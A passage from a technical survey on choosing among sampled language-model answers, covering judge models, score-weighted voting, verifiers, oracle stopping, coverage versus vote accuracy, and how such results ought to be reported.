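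A judge that scores solutions one at a time needs a consistent scale. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) tested two language models as judges of solutions to 498 causal reasoning problems. The 12-billion-parameter model gave its top score to 78% of the candidates, so it had little basis for choosing among them. The 72-billion-parameter model used a wider range of scores and wrote substantive critiques, but its choices were about as accurate as a plurality vote. *V1* (2026) attributes this kind of problem to judging each solution with nothing to compare it to, and has the model judge candidates in pairs. Other judges read all the candidates together.

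Once the judge has scored the samples, a system can use best-of-n, which returns the sample with the highest score. It can also use score-weighted voting, which adds up the scores of all samples with the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total. If every sample gets the same score, score-weighted voting is the same as majority voting.

Two of the invented problems in the first section show how these rules differ. On problem D, the right answer, 18, appeared once, and the wrong answer 24 appeared five times. Suppose the judge gives the 18 a score of 0.9, each 24 a score of 0.3, and every other sample a lower score. Best-of-n returns 18, but score-weighted voting returns 24, whose scores add up to 1.5. On problem C, the right answer, 7, appeared three times, and the wrong answer 9 appeared six times. Suppose the judge gives each 7 a score of 0.8, mistakenly gives one of the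 9s a score of 0.9, and gives every other sample 0.2. Best-of-n returns 9, but score-weighted voting returns 7, with a total of 2.4 against 1.9.

Best-of-n can therefore find a right answer that appears only once, but a single bad score can mislead it. Each extra sample adds another chance of such a mistake, which may help explain why the reward model that Brown and colleagues tested stopped improving at around 100 samples. Score-weighted voting is less sensitive to one bad score, but it still needs informative scores. Weighting votes by the solver's own confidence made almost no difference in the experiments described earlier.

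### Counting rescues and regressions

When a judge replaces the majority answer, it may rescue a problem that the vote got wrong or spoil one that the vote got right. If it makes R rescues and D regressions on N problems, then

change in accuracy = (R − D) / N.

A method that only selects among the samples can beat the vote only where the vote is wrong but the right answer was sampled, so it can gain at most the vote's selection gap. It can't solve a problem like E in the first section, whose right answer was never sampled. It can lose accuracy on any problem where the vote is right but some samples disagree.

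Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, applied this accounting to 150 problems from five recent mathematics contests, using three open reasoning models: an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs (R1-8B), gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. With 16 samples per problem, the vote was right 78.4% of the time on average and coverage was 87.7%, so a perfect judge of these samples would gain 9.3 points. It would leave more than half of the wrong votes uncorrected, because the right answer appeared among the samples in only 43% of those cases (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%).

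The main methods tested produce new answers, so they can also solve problems that every original sample got wrong. Each method generated eight new responses and replaced the majority answer only if enough of them agreed on a different one. The responses came from more reasoning by the same model, from running programs that the model wrote, or from a second model, called the helper. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points. Each helper row covers three pairs of models.

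| Source of the new answers | 5 of 8 agree | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, more reasoning | +0.74 | +0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Same model, executed programs | +2.15 | +2.59 | +2.52 | +1.70 |
| More accurate helper | +8.59 | +5.03 | +3.19 | +0.30 |
| Less accurate helper | −1.19 | −0.67 | +0.22 | +0.52 |

More reasoning by the same model rarely changed the vote. When the vote was wrong and five matching responses were enough to replace it, the new responses confirmed the wrong answer 31% of the time. Another 60% of the time, too few of them agreed on any answer.

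Executed programs rescued more answers than they spoiled at every threshold. Requiring five matching programs gave 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions per 100 cases, while requiring six gave 2.59 rescues and no regressions. At the five-program threshold, the programs confirmed a wrong vote only 11% of the time, repeating the model's original mistake less often than further reasoning did. Their main weakness was that many produced no usable answer.

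Running the programs may matter in itself. In an earlier test with gpt-oss-20b, running them raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while asking the model to predict the output of the same programs led to no changes at the same threshold. That gain depended on only five problems. Ma and Zhang also point out that a program can run successfully and still solve the wrong problem.

The largest gains came from a more accurate helper, but the helper scored slightly higher on its own. With Qwen3-30B as its helper, R1-8B improved from 69.6% to 83.6%. Qwen3-30B scored 84.2% by voting over 16 of its own samples, and 84.0% by voting over the eight responses it had supplied as a helper. The 16 samples from R1-8B therefore added computation without improving accuracy.

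The best combination, gpt-oss-20b with Qwen3-30B as its helper, scored 86.0%. This was 1.8 points above Qwen3-30B alone (confidence interval −0.7 to +4.4), so the data don't establish that the combination was better.

Requiring more agreement reduced the number of changes but didn't always make them more reliable. For more accurate helpers, the share of changes that were rescues fell from 84% with seven matching responses to 54% with all eight. The 54% figure comes from only five problems, so the drop may be due to chance.

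Ma and Zhang also tried judges that could only select from a model's leading answers. When a model judged its own answers, and could replace the majority answer only if its checks unanimously rejected that answer and accepted another, accuracy rose by just 0.1 points. The stronger gpt-oss-120b, choosing among R1-8B's leading answers, raised accuracy by 4.9 points on the test problems but lowered it by 1.1 points on the development problems.

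### When a verdict should overturn a vote

*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tests different judges on the same samples with the same prompt. Small models with 4 to 12 billion parameters drew four samples per problem. If the answers differed, a judge read one solution for each answer without seeing the vote counts. The judge was either the same small model that drew the samples or gpt-oss-120b, a much larger reasoning model.

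In the main method, the judge had to follow a checklist, quoting the facts each solution relied on and marking whether the solution used them correctly. If the judge approved none of the solutions, the system kept the majority answer. The researchers also let gpt-oss-120b judge in free-form text. JEEBench consists of problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

| Test | Majority vote | Solver judges, checklist | gpt-oss-120b judges, checklist | gpt-oss-120b judges, free-form | Coverage |
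|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.5% | 85.1% | 93.5% | 94.1% | 94.5% |
| MATH-500 | 56.4% | 54.1% | 62.3% | 66.0% | 68.8% |
| JEEBench | 24.0% | 21.8% | 27.5% | 36.7% | 41.8% |

With the same checklist, the stronger judge chose answers more accurately than the majority vote, while the solver acting as judge did worse than the vote. The free-form judge recovered 93%, 78% and 71% of the selection gap on the three tests. In total, it corrected 264 wrong majority answers and replaced only six correct ones with wrong ones.

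Agrawal and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the judge's evidence with the evidence in the vote. On their GSM8K development problems, an answer with three of the four votes was right 77.8% of the time, and an answer with one vote was right 9.7% of the time. These rates correspond to odds of about 3.5 to 1 and 0.11 to 1, so the majority answer starts with odds about 32 times as high.

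A judge's approval multiplies the odds of an answer by a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = share of right answers approved / share of wrong answers approved.

The judge's approval should overturn a 3–1 vote only if this ratio is above about 32. The ratio must be about 10 for a one-vote answer to replace a two-vote answer, and any ratio above 1 is enough to break a tie.

When the solver judged itself, the ratio was 1.6 on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH-500, so its approval was useful only for breaking ties. When gpt-oss-120b judged with the checklist, the ratio was 47.5 on GSM8K, 11.8 on MATH-500 and 48.9 on JEEBench. Most of the votes gpt-oss-120b overturned were close, where the required ratio was low.

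A high ratio doesn't guarantee a large gain. On JEEBench, the checklist judge approved only 25% of the right answers and about 0.5% of the wrong ones. Its approvals were very reliable, but it usually approved nothing and left the vote unchanged.

A solver can also repeat its own mistake when it checks its work. In one problem, the pay was $4 for each lawn mowing after the first four. The solver quoted this condition correctly, then approved a solution that included pay for every mowing. In 83% of 41 self-checks on deliberately altered problems, the solver discussed the altered condition and still approved a solution that misused it.

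The study didn't measure how well gpt-oss-120b answers the problems itself. Half of the problems were altered versions of the originals, kept only if gpt-oss-120b solved them correctly. If it gave those answers again, it would score about 50% on JEEBench from the altered half alone, which is higher than the free-form judge's 36.7% and even the small models' coverage. On the original problems, the free-form judge still beat the vote by 4.5 to 13.2 points, so this filter doesn't explain its gains over voting.

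Judges about as strong as the solver have shown much smaller gains. In the dollar-cost study described in the third section, Yang and colleagues had five models write three answers to each problem in a mathematics set and then choose one. The models' choices were right in 186 of 292 cases and a vote over the same answers was right in 182, a difference that could be due to chance. Voting cost 12% to 21% less.

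For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a vote over the same three answers would have solved two fewer of the 60 problems than the judge did and cut the cost per problem from $0.176 to $0.144. Claude Opus 5.5, answering each problem once, solved 57 of the 60 at $0.103 per problem.

On programming problems, the models' choices produced 376 correct submissions out of 500. Choosing the program that passed the most public examples produced 453. Much of the difference arose because the models often returned no usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases would have raised their total to 437.

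### Two judges trained on a model's samples

A small judge can be effective if it learns from the solver's own right and wrong answers. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, trained a copy of Qwen3-0.6B to work backward from a problem and an answer, estimating how probable the solver's written reasoning is. It learns to give higher probabilities to reasoning that led to right answers. The system then scores 32 samples this way and returns the one with the highest score.

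Korman tested this on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines four numbers to reach a target. The scores cover only problems with both right and wrong samples, because on the others any choice of sample would get the same score.

| Problems | Number | Majority vote | Inverse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, right samples in the minority | 1,387 | 38.8% | 92.9% |
| Countdown, right samples in the majority | 2,096 | 99.1% | 99.5% |
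| GSM8K, right samples in the minority | 141 | 19.3% | 38.3% |
| GSM8K, right samples in the majority | 331 | 99.7% | 92.7% |

Across Countdown, the inverse model cut the share of wrong selections from 24.7% to 3.1%. On GSM8K, it was right 76.5% of the time and the vote 75.4%, a difference within the noise. It solved about 27 more GSM8K problems than the vote where a minority of samples were right, but about 23 fewer of the others.

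A deployed system wouldn't need a learned judge for Countdown, because a short program could check the answers perfectly by doing the arithmetic. Choosing the shortest solution was right 86.9% of the time, so length alone gave about half of the improvement over voting. Korman suggests that Countdown suits the inverse model because each answer is a whole arithmetic expression, which reveals more of the reasoning than the single number that answers a GSM8K problem.

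The multi-sequence verifier by Kim and colleagues uses information from all the samples together. It is a small network that takes as input the solver's internal states at each final answer and the share of samples that agree with that answer. It can learn when agreement suggests an answer is correct and when a rare answer deserves a high score.

With 64 samples from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the verifier was right on 58.7% of AMC problems. A step-level reward model with 7 billion parameters scored 55.2%, the best of the other methods. Score-weighted voting made the reward model less accurate on all five mathematics tests. In one of the paper's examples, a judge gave the only right sample the highest score, but it lost the weighted vote because only one sample had that answer.

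A version of the same network that processed one sample at a time did no better than a simpler judge, so the gain came from processing the samples together. The advantage was clear only with 16 samples or more. The method requires access to the solver's internal states, which users of most commercial models don't have.

### How often the judge acts

A judge can be accurate and still add little if it rarely has anything to say. Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, separates these effects using fixed sets of five samples. Call a problem recoverable if the first sample is wrong and another is right. The gain over returning the first sample is then

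gain = A × q − B × h.

A is the share of problems that are recoverable and on which the judge has usable evidence, and q is the chance that the judge picks a right answer on those problems. B is the share of problems on which the first sample is right and the judge has usable evidence, and h is the chance that the judge picks a wrong answer on those problems.

Hu applied this to programs that Qwen3.6-35B wrote for LiveCodeBench, in 2,888 cases. The baseline is the first sample because voting doesn't suit programs.

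| Method | Rescues | Regressions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 0 | 0 | 72.3% |
| Smaller model from another family chooses | 175 | 118 | 74.3% |
| Tests written by the model | 80 | 2 | 75.0% |
| Model from the same family chooses | 199 | 98 | 75.8% |
| Public tests | 235 | 0 | 80.5% |
| Coverage | 339 | 0 | 84.1% |

The same-family judge and the tests written by the model produced similar accuracy in different ways. The judge returned a usable choice almost every time. It replaced many incorrect first programs with correct ones and did the reverse about half as often. At least one program passed the model's own tests in only 36% of cases; in the rest, the system kept the first program. Even when tests existed, they were poor evidence of correctness, agreeing with the official verdict on just 53% of programs. The tests are preferable if the priority is to avoid breaking working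 code, but there is little reason to prefer either method for average accuracy.

Public tests were much better, with 93% agreement, but Hu calls them a partial oracle because they come with the benchmark. Even though they caused no regressions, they left 104 recoverable cases unsolved.

A judge had very little to gain on GPQA Diamond. All five samples gave the same answer in 88% of cases, and only 18 of the 594 cases were recoverable. The same-family judge corrected five of these but changed 15 (5%) of the 283 right first answers to wrong ones, so accuracy fell by 1.7 points.

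On hard MATH problems, the same-family judge corrected 17 of the majority vote's wrong answers but replaced 41 of its right answers with wrong ones, a loss of 3.2 points. A program that recognized more equivalent answers before counting votes corrected 39 and lost four, a gain of 4.7 points. Some of the apparent need for a judge therefore came from counting equivalent answers as different.

These results suggest that a judge helps only on a narrow set of problems. The samples have to include a right answer that loses the vote, and the judge has to recognize it without overturning too many votes that were right. Disagreement among the samples is a useful sign that the judge has different answers to choose between, but it doesn't flag problems where every sample gives the same wrong answer. On JEEBench, Agrawal and colleagues found that 46% of unanimous answers were wrong.

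### How laboratories choose among parallel attempts

AI companies also use judges to raise their published scores. When Anthropic introduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking in 2025, it discussed choosing among parallel attempts by majority voting, by asking a second copy of Claude to check the work, or by using a learned scoring function (quoted in Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling*). All three methods work without access to the correct answer.

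The model scored 84.8% on GPQA using parallel attempts, according to R&D World. Such a score can fairly measure the whole system, but it isn't the accuracy a user gets from one ordinary attempt.

In *SOTA on SWE-bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, All Hands AI, the company behind the coding agent OpenHands, selects patches using tests and then a trained judge. The system discards patches that break existing behavior or fail to fix a reproduction of the reported problem. The judge then scores the remaining patches, and the system submits the highest-scoring one. This raised the share of resolved issues from 60.6% with one attempt to 66.4% with five. A user could expect a similar gain only if the system can write good reproduction tests for a new issue.

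Other published scores involve no selection. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on SRE-Bench, a test of software reverse engineering, with one attempt and 99.2% within four. The second figure is coverage, so a judge choosing among the four attempts could raise the one-attempt score by at most 11.2 points.

### Is checking easier than solving?

The case for better judges starts from the fact that checking a solution can take less work than finding one, as it clearly does for the SAT problems in the third section. *Variation in Verification* (2025) cites this asymmetry as a reason to study checking as a separate ability. It also finds that a judge's success depends on the judge, the difficulty of the problem, and the strength of the model that wrote the solution.

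In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to advanced mathematics problems and then checked their own work step by step, while people marked which steps were right. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. According to the paper, this is a hopeful sign that judges may not have to be as strong as the best solvers.

But that comparison sets a low bar. If 70 of 100 steps are right, a judge that approves every step agrees with the human markers on 70 of them, so its score equals the share of correct steps. A higher score means that the judge rejected more bad steps than good ones. This is evidence of self-checking, but it doesn't show that the judge could reliably pick the right solution from several plausible ones.

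The opposing view is that a judge often makes the same mistakes as the solver, as in the lawn-mowing problem. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that selecting answers by agreement among different models worked better than using a single model as judge on all seven of the paper's tests. A panel of three open models beat ordinary self-consistency by 16.7 points on AIME 2024 and 3.6 points on GPQA. The paper also reports that frontier models in a panel, including Claude Opus 4.8, made different enough mistakes for their agreement to be informative.

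Using a different model isn't enough by itself. Hu's judge from another family was smaller than the same-family judge and made fewer rescues and more regressions. The large gains in Agrawal and colleagues' study came from a judge that was both different from the solvers and much stronger, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Beating one model's vote also doesn't show that a panel is better than its strongest member, and most of Ma and Zhang's combinations did not beat their strongest member.

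Whether checking an answer is easier than producing one also depends on the task. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews work that found no advantage for checking on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and other work in which models were better at producing answers than at verifying them. Confirming a fact can require the same knowledge as recalling it, whereas a judge can check an equation by calculation.

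Training may also reduce how much a judge can add. *The Future of Facts* describes a theory in which a model that repeatedly learns from its own judgments becomes as good at producing answers as it is at checking them. Its first answers would improve, leaving fewer errors that it could catch by checking its own work.

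## How should a result that used an oracle be reported?

A score that depended on an oracle should appear next to scores that did not, so that a reader can work out what a user would get. The reader needs to know five things:

- whether the correct answers chose an answer or stopped the process, or only scored the finished result
- how many samples or model calls each problem received
- what rule picked the answer
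- how that rule treated ties and samples with no answer
- what a majority vote scores at the same cost

### Existing checklists

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed research on self-correction and turned the faults they found into a checklist. A study that claims a model can improve its own answer has to compare the revised answer with the first one. If the study claims that revision is better than other methods, it has to compare revision with strong alternatives, such as self-consistency, using a similar amount of computation.

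The checklist forbids oracle information for either claim. Kamoi and colleagues call the label-based experiments in RCI and Reflexion "unrealistic" because no real application could run them. The ban on oracle information is too strict for a study that openly measures an upper bound, but it is right for any claim that a model corrects itself.

The first answer also has to be the best one the model can give with the same resources. RARR, a method from 2023, searches the web to fix mistakes in an answer but not to write the first answer, so its gain combines the benefits of revising and searching. The checklist also requires a study that finds revision doesn't work to have used strong revision prompts.

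Huang and colleagues similarly recommend analyzing inference cost, including baselines that use several samples, and putting equal effort into the first prompt and the revision prompt. They also note that some papers mention their use of labels only in less prominent sections. If the answer key affected the main score, the abstract should mention this, since many people read only the abstract.

Kamoi and colleagues recommend measuring the model's feedback directly, for example by how often it detects an error. It also helps to report the rates of rescues and regressions separately, so that readers can use the formulas in the second section to estimate how the method would do without the oracle.

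### Rewriting a claim

An abstract that reads "our method raises accuracy from 70% to 90%" could describe the invented reviser from the second section after five rounds with oracle stopping. If each round takes two model calls, the first answer and five rounds take 11 calls in total. The table gives the reviser's scores with and without the oracle, and invented scores for independent samples from the same model.

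| | One sample | Vote over 11 samples | Method without oracle | Method with oracle | Coverage of 6 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 70% | 78% | 67% | 90% | 92% |
| Calls per problem | 1 | 11 | 11 | 3 on average, 11 at most | 6 |

Without the oracle, the method scores 3 points below a single sample, so a user would do better to keep the first answer. It also scores 11 points below majority voting with the same number of calls. Access to the answer key accounts for the full 23-point difference between the method's scores with and without the oracle.

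The last column shows whether revision reaches right answers that sampling would miss. It uses six samples because the oracle checks at most six answers in the loop, the first answer and five revisions. Independent samples do slightly better, so reading the earlier answer didn't help. If the method had scored 97% with the oracle, revision would have reached right answers that the six samples missed, and it would be worth looking for a usable way to recognize them.

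The oracle also makes the method appear to need fewer calls than it does. It ends the loop after one call on 70% of the problems, which brings the average down to about three calls. A system without the answer key can't stop as soon as it reaches a correct answer, so it has to make all 11 calls. Comparing the method with a vote over three samples would therefore understate the number of calls it needs.

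An accurate abstract would read: "Five rounds of revision lower accuracy from 70% to 67%, while a vote using the same compute reaches 78%. When the answer key is used to decide when to stop revising, accuracy reaches 90%, compared with 92% for six independent samples."

Reporting both vote accuracy and coverage can change which settings look best. Cheng compared two ways of spending 512 denoising steps on each MATH500 problem. Drawing 64 samples of eight steps each gave 68.4% coverage but 27.8% vote accuracy. Drawing eight samples of 64 steps each, the setting described in the first section, gave 53.8% coverage and 38.8% vote accuracy. A developer who saw only coverage would choose the first option, which is 11 points less accurate for users who have no checker and must rely on the vote.

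### Ties, missing answers and answer counts

Many published logs record only whether each sample was right. That is enough to calculate coverage but not vote accuracy, which also depends on whether the wrong answers agree. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) give an example in *Which Answers Agree?* where eight of 20 samples are right and the vote uses nine of the 20, drawn at random. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong samples all give the same answer, and 97.8% of the time if they all give different answers.

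Real logs leave less uncertainty than this, but still a lot. Gui and colleagues calculated the range of possible vote accuracies for four model configurations on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. With nine votes and only right-or-wrong labels, the range was 16 to 33 points wide. Knowing how many samples had no valid answer and how many options each question had narrowed it to between 8 and 14 points. A count for every answer determines vote accuracy exactly, so they recommend that benchmarks release those counts.

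The rule for missing answers can matter more than the choice of method. In older samples from the Adaptive-Consistency study, 22.6% of outputs had no valid answer. Counting these as votes for one shared wrong answer, instead of leaving them out of the vote, changed accuracy by up to 49 points. On SuperGPQA and GPQA, where invalid outputs were rare, the same choice changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points. The rule for extracting answers matters too. Accepting only boxed answers, instead of using a mathematical parser, lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's vote accuracy on MATH-500 from 54.9% to 37.4%.

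Ties matter most when there are few samples. If a study draws two samples and counts every tie that includes the right answer as correct, it is using the answer key to break ties, so its "vote accuracy" is coverage. With many samples, the choice between fair tie rules makes little difference. The first two versions of Bahuguna's paper described random tie-breaking, while the code used alphabetical order. With up to 64 samples, this mismatch affected only the third decimal place.

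### An oracle that picks the best system

Some studies use an oracle to choose the best of several models or settings for each problem. If the same samples determine both the choice and the score, luck inflates the result. Suppose five settings are identical, and each has a 50% chance of solving any given problem. If each setting answers once, the oracle scores 97%, because at least one answer is right on that share of the problems. If the setting chosen for each problem answered it again, the score would be 50%.

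Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) measured this effect in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*. They trained five copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that reads text and images, changing only the random seed. Each copy answered each of 240 geometry problems 16 times. They counted a problem as covered if a copy's success rate was at least 10%, which meant at least two right answers out of 16. This "reliability coverage" differs from pass@k.

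An oracle that chose the best copy for each problem scored 11.3 percentage points above the best single copy. That seems to show that the copies have different strengths. To test this, Cakiroglu and colleagues shuffled the results:

1. For each problem, pool the 80 right-or-wrong results from the five copies.
2. Deal them at random into five groups of 16, as if each group came from one copy.
3. Calculate the oracle's advantage again.
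4. Repeat this 2,000 times.

After shuffling, any difference between the groups is due to chance, but the oracle still had an average advantage of 9.6 points. Chance could therefore explain most of the original 11.3-point advantage. The remaining 1.7 points were not statistically significant (p = 0.074).

A simpler check, choosing with half of the samples and scoring with the other half, reduced the oracle's advantage to 2.0 points. Bahuguna's oracle, which chose how many votes to take on each problem, lost 2.2 and 2.6 points under the same kind of check.

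These tests can miss real differences. With 16 answers per copy, the shuffling test detected the oracle's advantage in only half of the simulations where the true advantage was about 5 points. Cakiroglu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how large an effect the test could have detected, along with the oracle's advantage before and after shuffling.

A real advantage may also be hard to use. When the researchers trained two copies more heavily on different datasets, the oracle's advantage was 5.4 points, compared with 3.2 after shuffling, a clearly significant difference. But none of the routers they tested, which choose a copy by looking at the problem, gained anything when a problem counted as covered at a 10% success rate. There were some gains at a 70% threshold, where the two copies' strengths differed more.

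### When 10,000 samples are worth about two

Repeated samples can make a benchmark average look much more precise than it is. Two samples of the same problem tend to be both right or both wrong, because the problem is easy or hard for the model. Survey researchers face the same issue when they interview several people from one household. Bay and Yearick apply their correction to language models:

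n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of samples per problem, and n_eff is the number of independent observations they are equivalent to. The correlation ρ measures how much problems differ in difficulty. It equals the variance of the success rates across problems divided by s(1 − s), where s is single-sample accuracy. It ranges from 0, when every problem is equally hard and each sample counts as an independent observation, to 1, when the model always solves some problems and never solves the others, so one sample per problem is enough.

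For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, Bay and Yearick estimated ρ at 0.47. At that value, 10,000 samples per problem have an effective sample size of 10,000/(1 + 9,999 × 0.47), or about 2.1. The effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ, also about 2.1, however many samples are drawn.

The table applies this to a benchmark of 128 problems on which the model's single-sample accuracy is 77%. The standard error, √(s(1 − s)/(128 × n_eff)), is the typical distance between the measured average and the model's average on all problems of the same kind.

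| Samples per problem | n_eff | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.7 points |
| 2 | 1.4 | 3.2 points |
| 10 | 1.9 | 2.7 points |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.6 points |

Treating all 1.28 million samples as independent would give a standard error of 0.04 points, about 70 times too small. One sample on each of 272 problems would estimate the average as precisely as 10,000 samples on each of 128 problems. Bay and Yearick therefore recommend reporting n_eff next to n and using extra computation to test more problems.

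This correction applies only to estimates of average accuracy on a wider set of problems. More samples still give a more precise score for the 128 problems themselves, and they may be worth drawing for coverage or majority voting.

### Benchmarks that allow several tries

Some benchmarks give every system more than one attempt. In ARC-AGI-2, a solver infers a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. The 2026 rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* require exactly two answers for each test grid and give full credit if either is right. The second answer allows for puzzles whose examples fit more than one rule.

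ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* applies a similar standard to people. In a study with more than 400 participants, at least two solved each task within two attempts. A system's score can therefore be compared with other systems' scores and with this human standard, but it may be higher than the accuracy of a system that must return one answer.

Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* describes the two-submission rule as pass@2. That term usually means that at least one of two random samples is right, but a competitor can draw many samples and submit the two best candidates. On the five invented problems in the first section, two random samples include a right answer 48% of the time on average. Submitting only the most common answer to each problem gets two of the five right, or 40%. Submitting the two most common answers gets three right, or 60%, because the right answer to problem C came second in the vote.

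Researchers reporting results on such a benchmark should explain how the system chose its answers and, where possible, give the score for its first choice alone. They should also say whether the system was told that its first answer was wrong before it gave the second. If it was, the second attempt is a round of oracle stopping.

### When every attempt has to succeed

Coverage counts a problem as solved if at least one attempt is right, but a business that uses an agent to process refunds needs it to succeed every time. A suitable measure for that business is the share of problems on which all k attempts are right, often written pass^k. If a model solves a problem with probability p, k independent attempts all succeed with probability p^k. With N samples per problem, c of them right, the estimate of pass^k is the average of C(c, k)/C(N, k) over the problems.

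For the same five invented problems, the two measures move in opposite directions as k grows:

| Attempts, k | At least one right | All right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 34% |
| 2 | 48% | 20% |
| 5 | 68% | 10% |
| 10 | 80% | 0% |

Even a model that is right 90% of the time on a task has only a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. Requiring every attempt to succeed can be too strict when occasional failures do little harm. Gui and colleagues mention a measure called G-Pass@k, which instead sets a threshold for how many of the k attempts must be right.

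The all-attempts measure suits repeated work that nobody checks, and it should be applied to the whole system a user would run. If that system uses majority voting, each attempt should be a complete vote, because testing individual samples would miss any reliability that voting adds.

### When coverage is the right number

Coverage is the right measure for studying whether a model can produce a right answer at all. For example, a researcher might use it to test whether training has given a model new abilities or only made its existing right answers more frequent. It doesn't matter here that a user couldn't pick out the right sample. If there are few possible answers, the report should also give the score random guessing would get with the same number of tries.

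It is also the right measure when the user has a sound checker, such as a proof assistant. Kamoi and colleagues cite Game of 24 as an example, a puzzle like Countdown in which the target is always 24. In such cases, the report should count the compute used by the checker as well as by the model.

The checker must be one the user will have in practice. SWE-bench's hidden tests run automatically, but they don't qualify because users won't have them. If a system would have to rely on weaker tests in practice, its main score should be based on the answers those tests select, and coverage should be reported separately as an upper bound.
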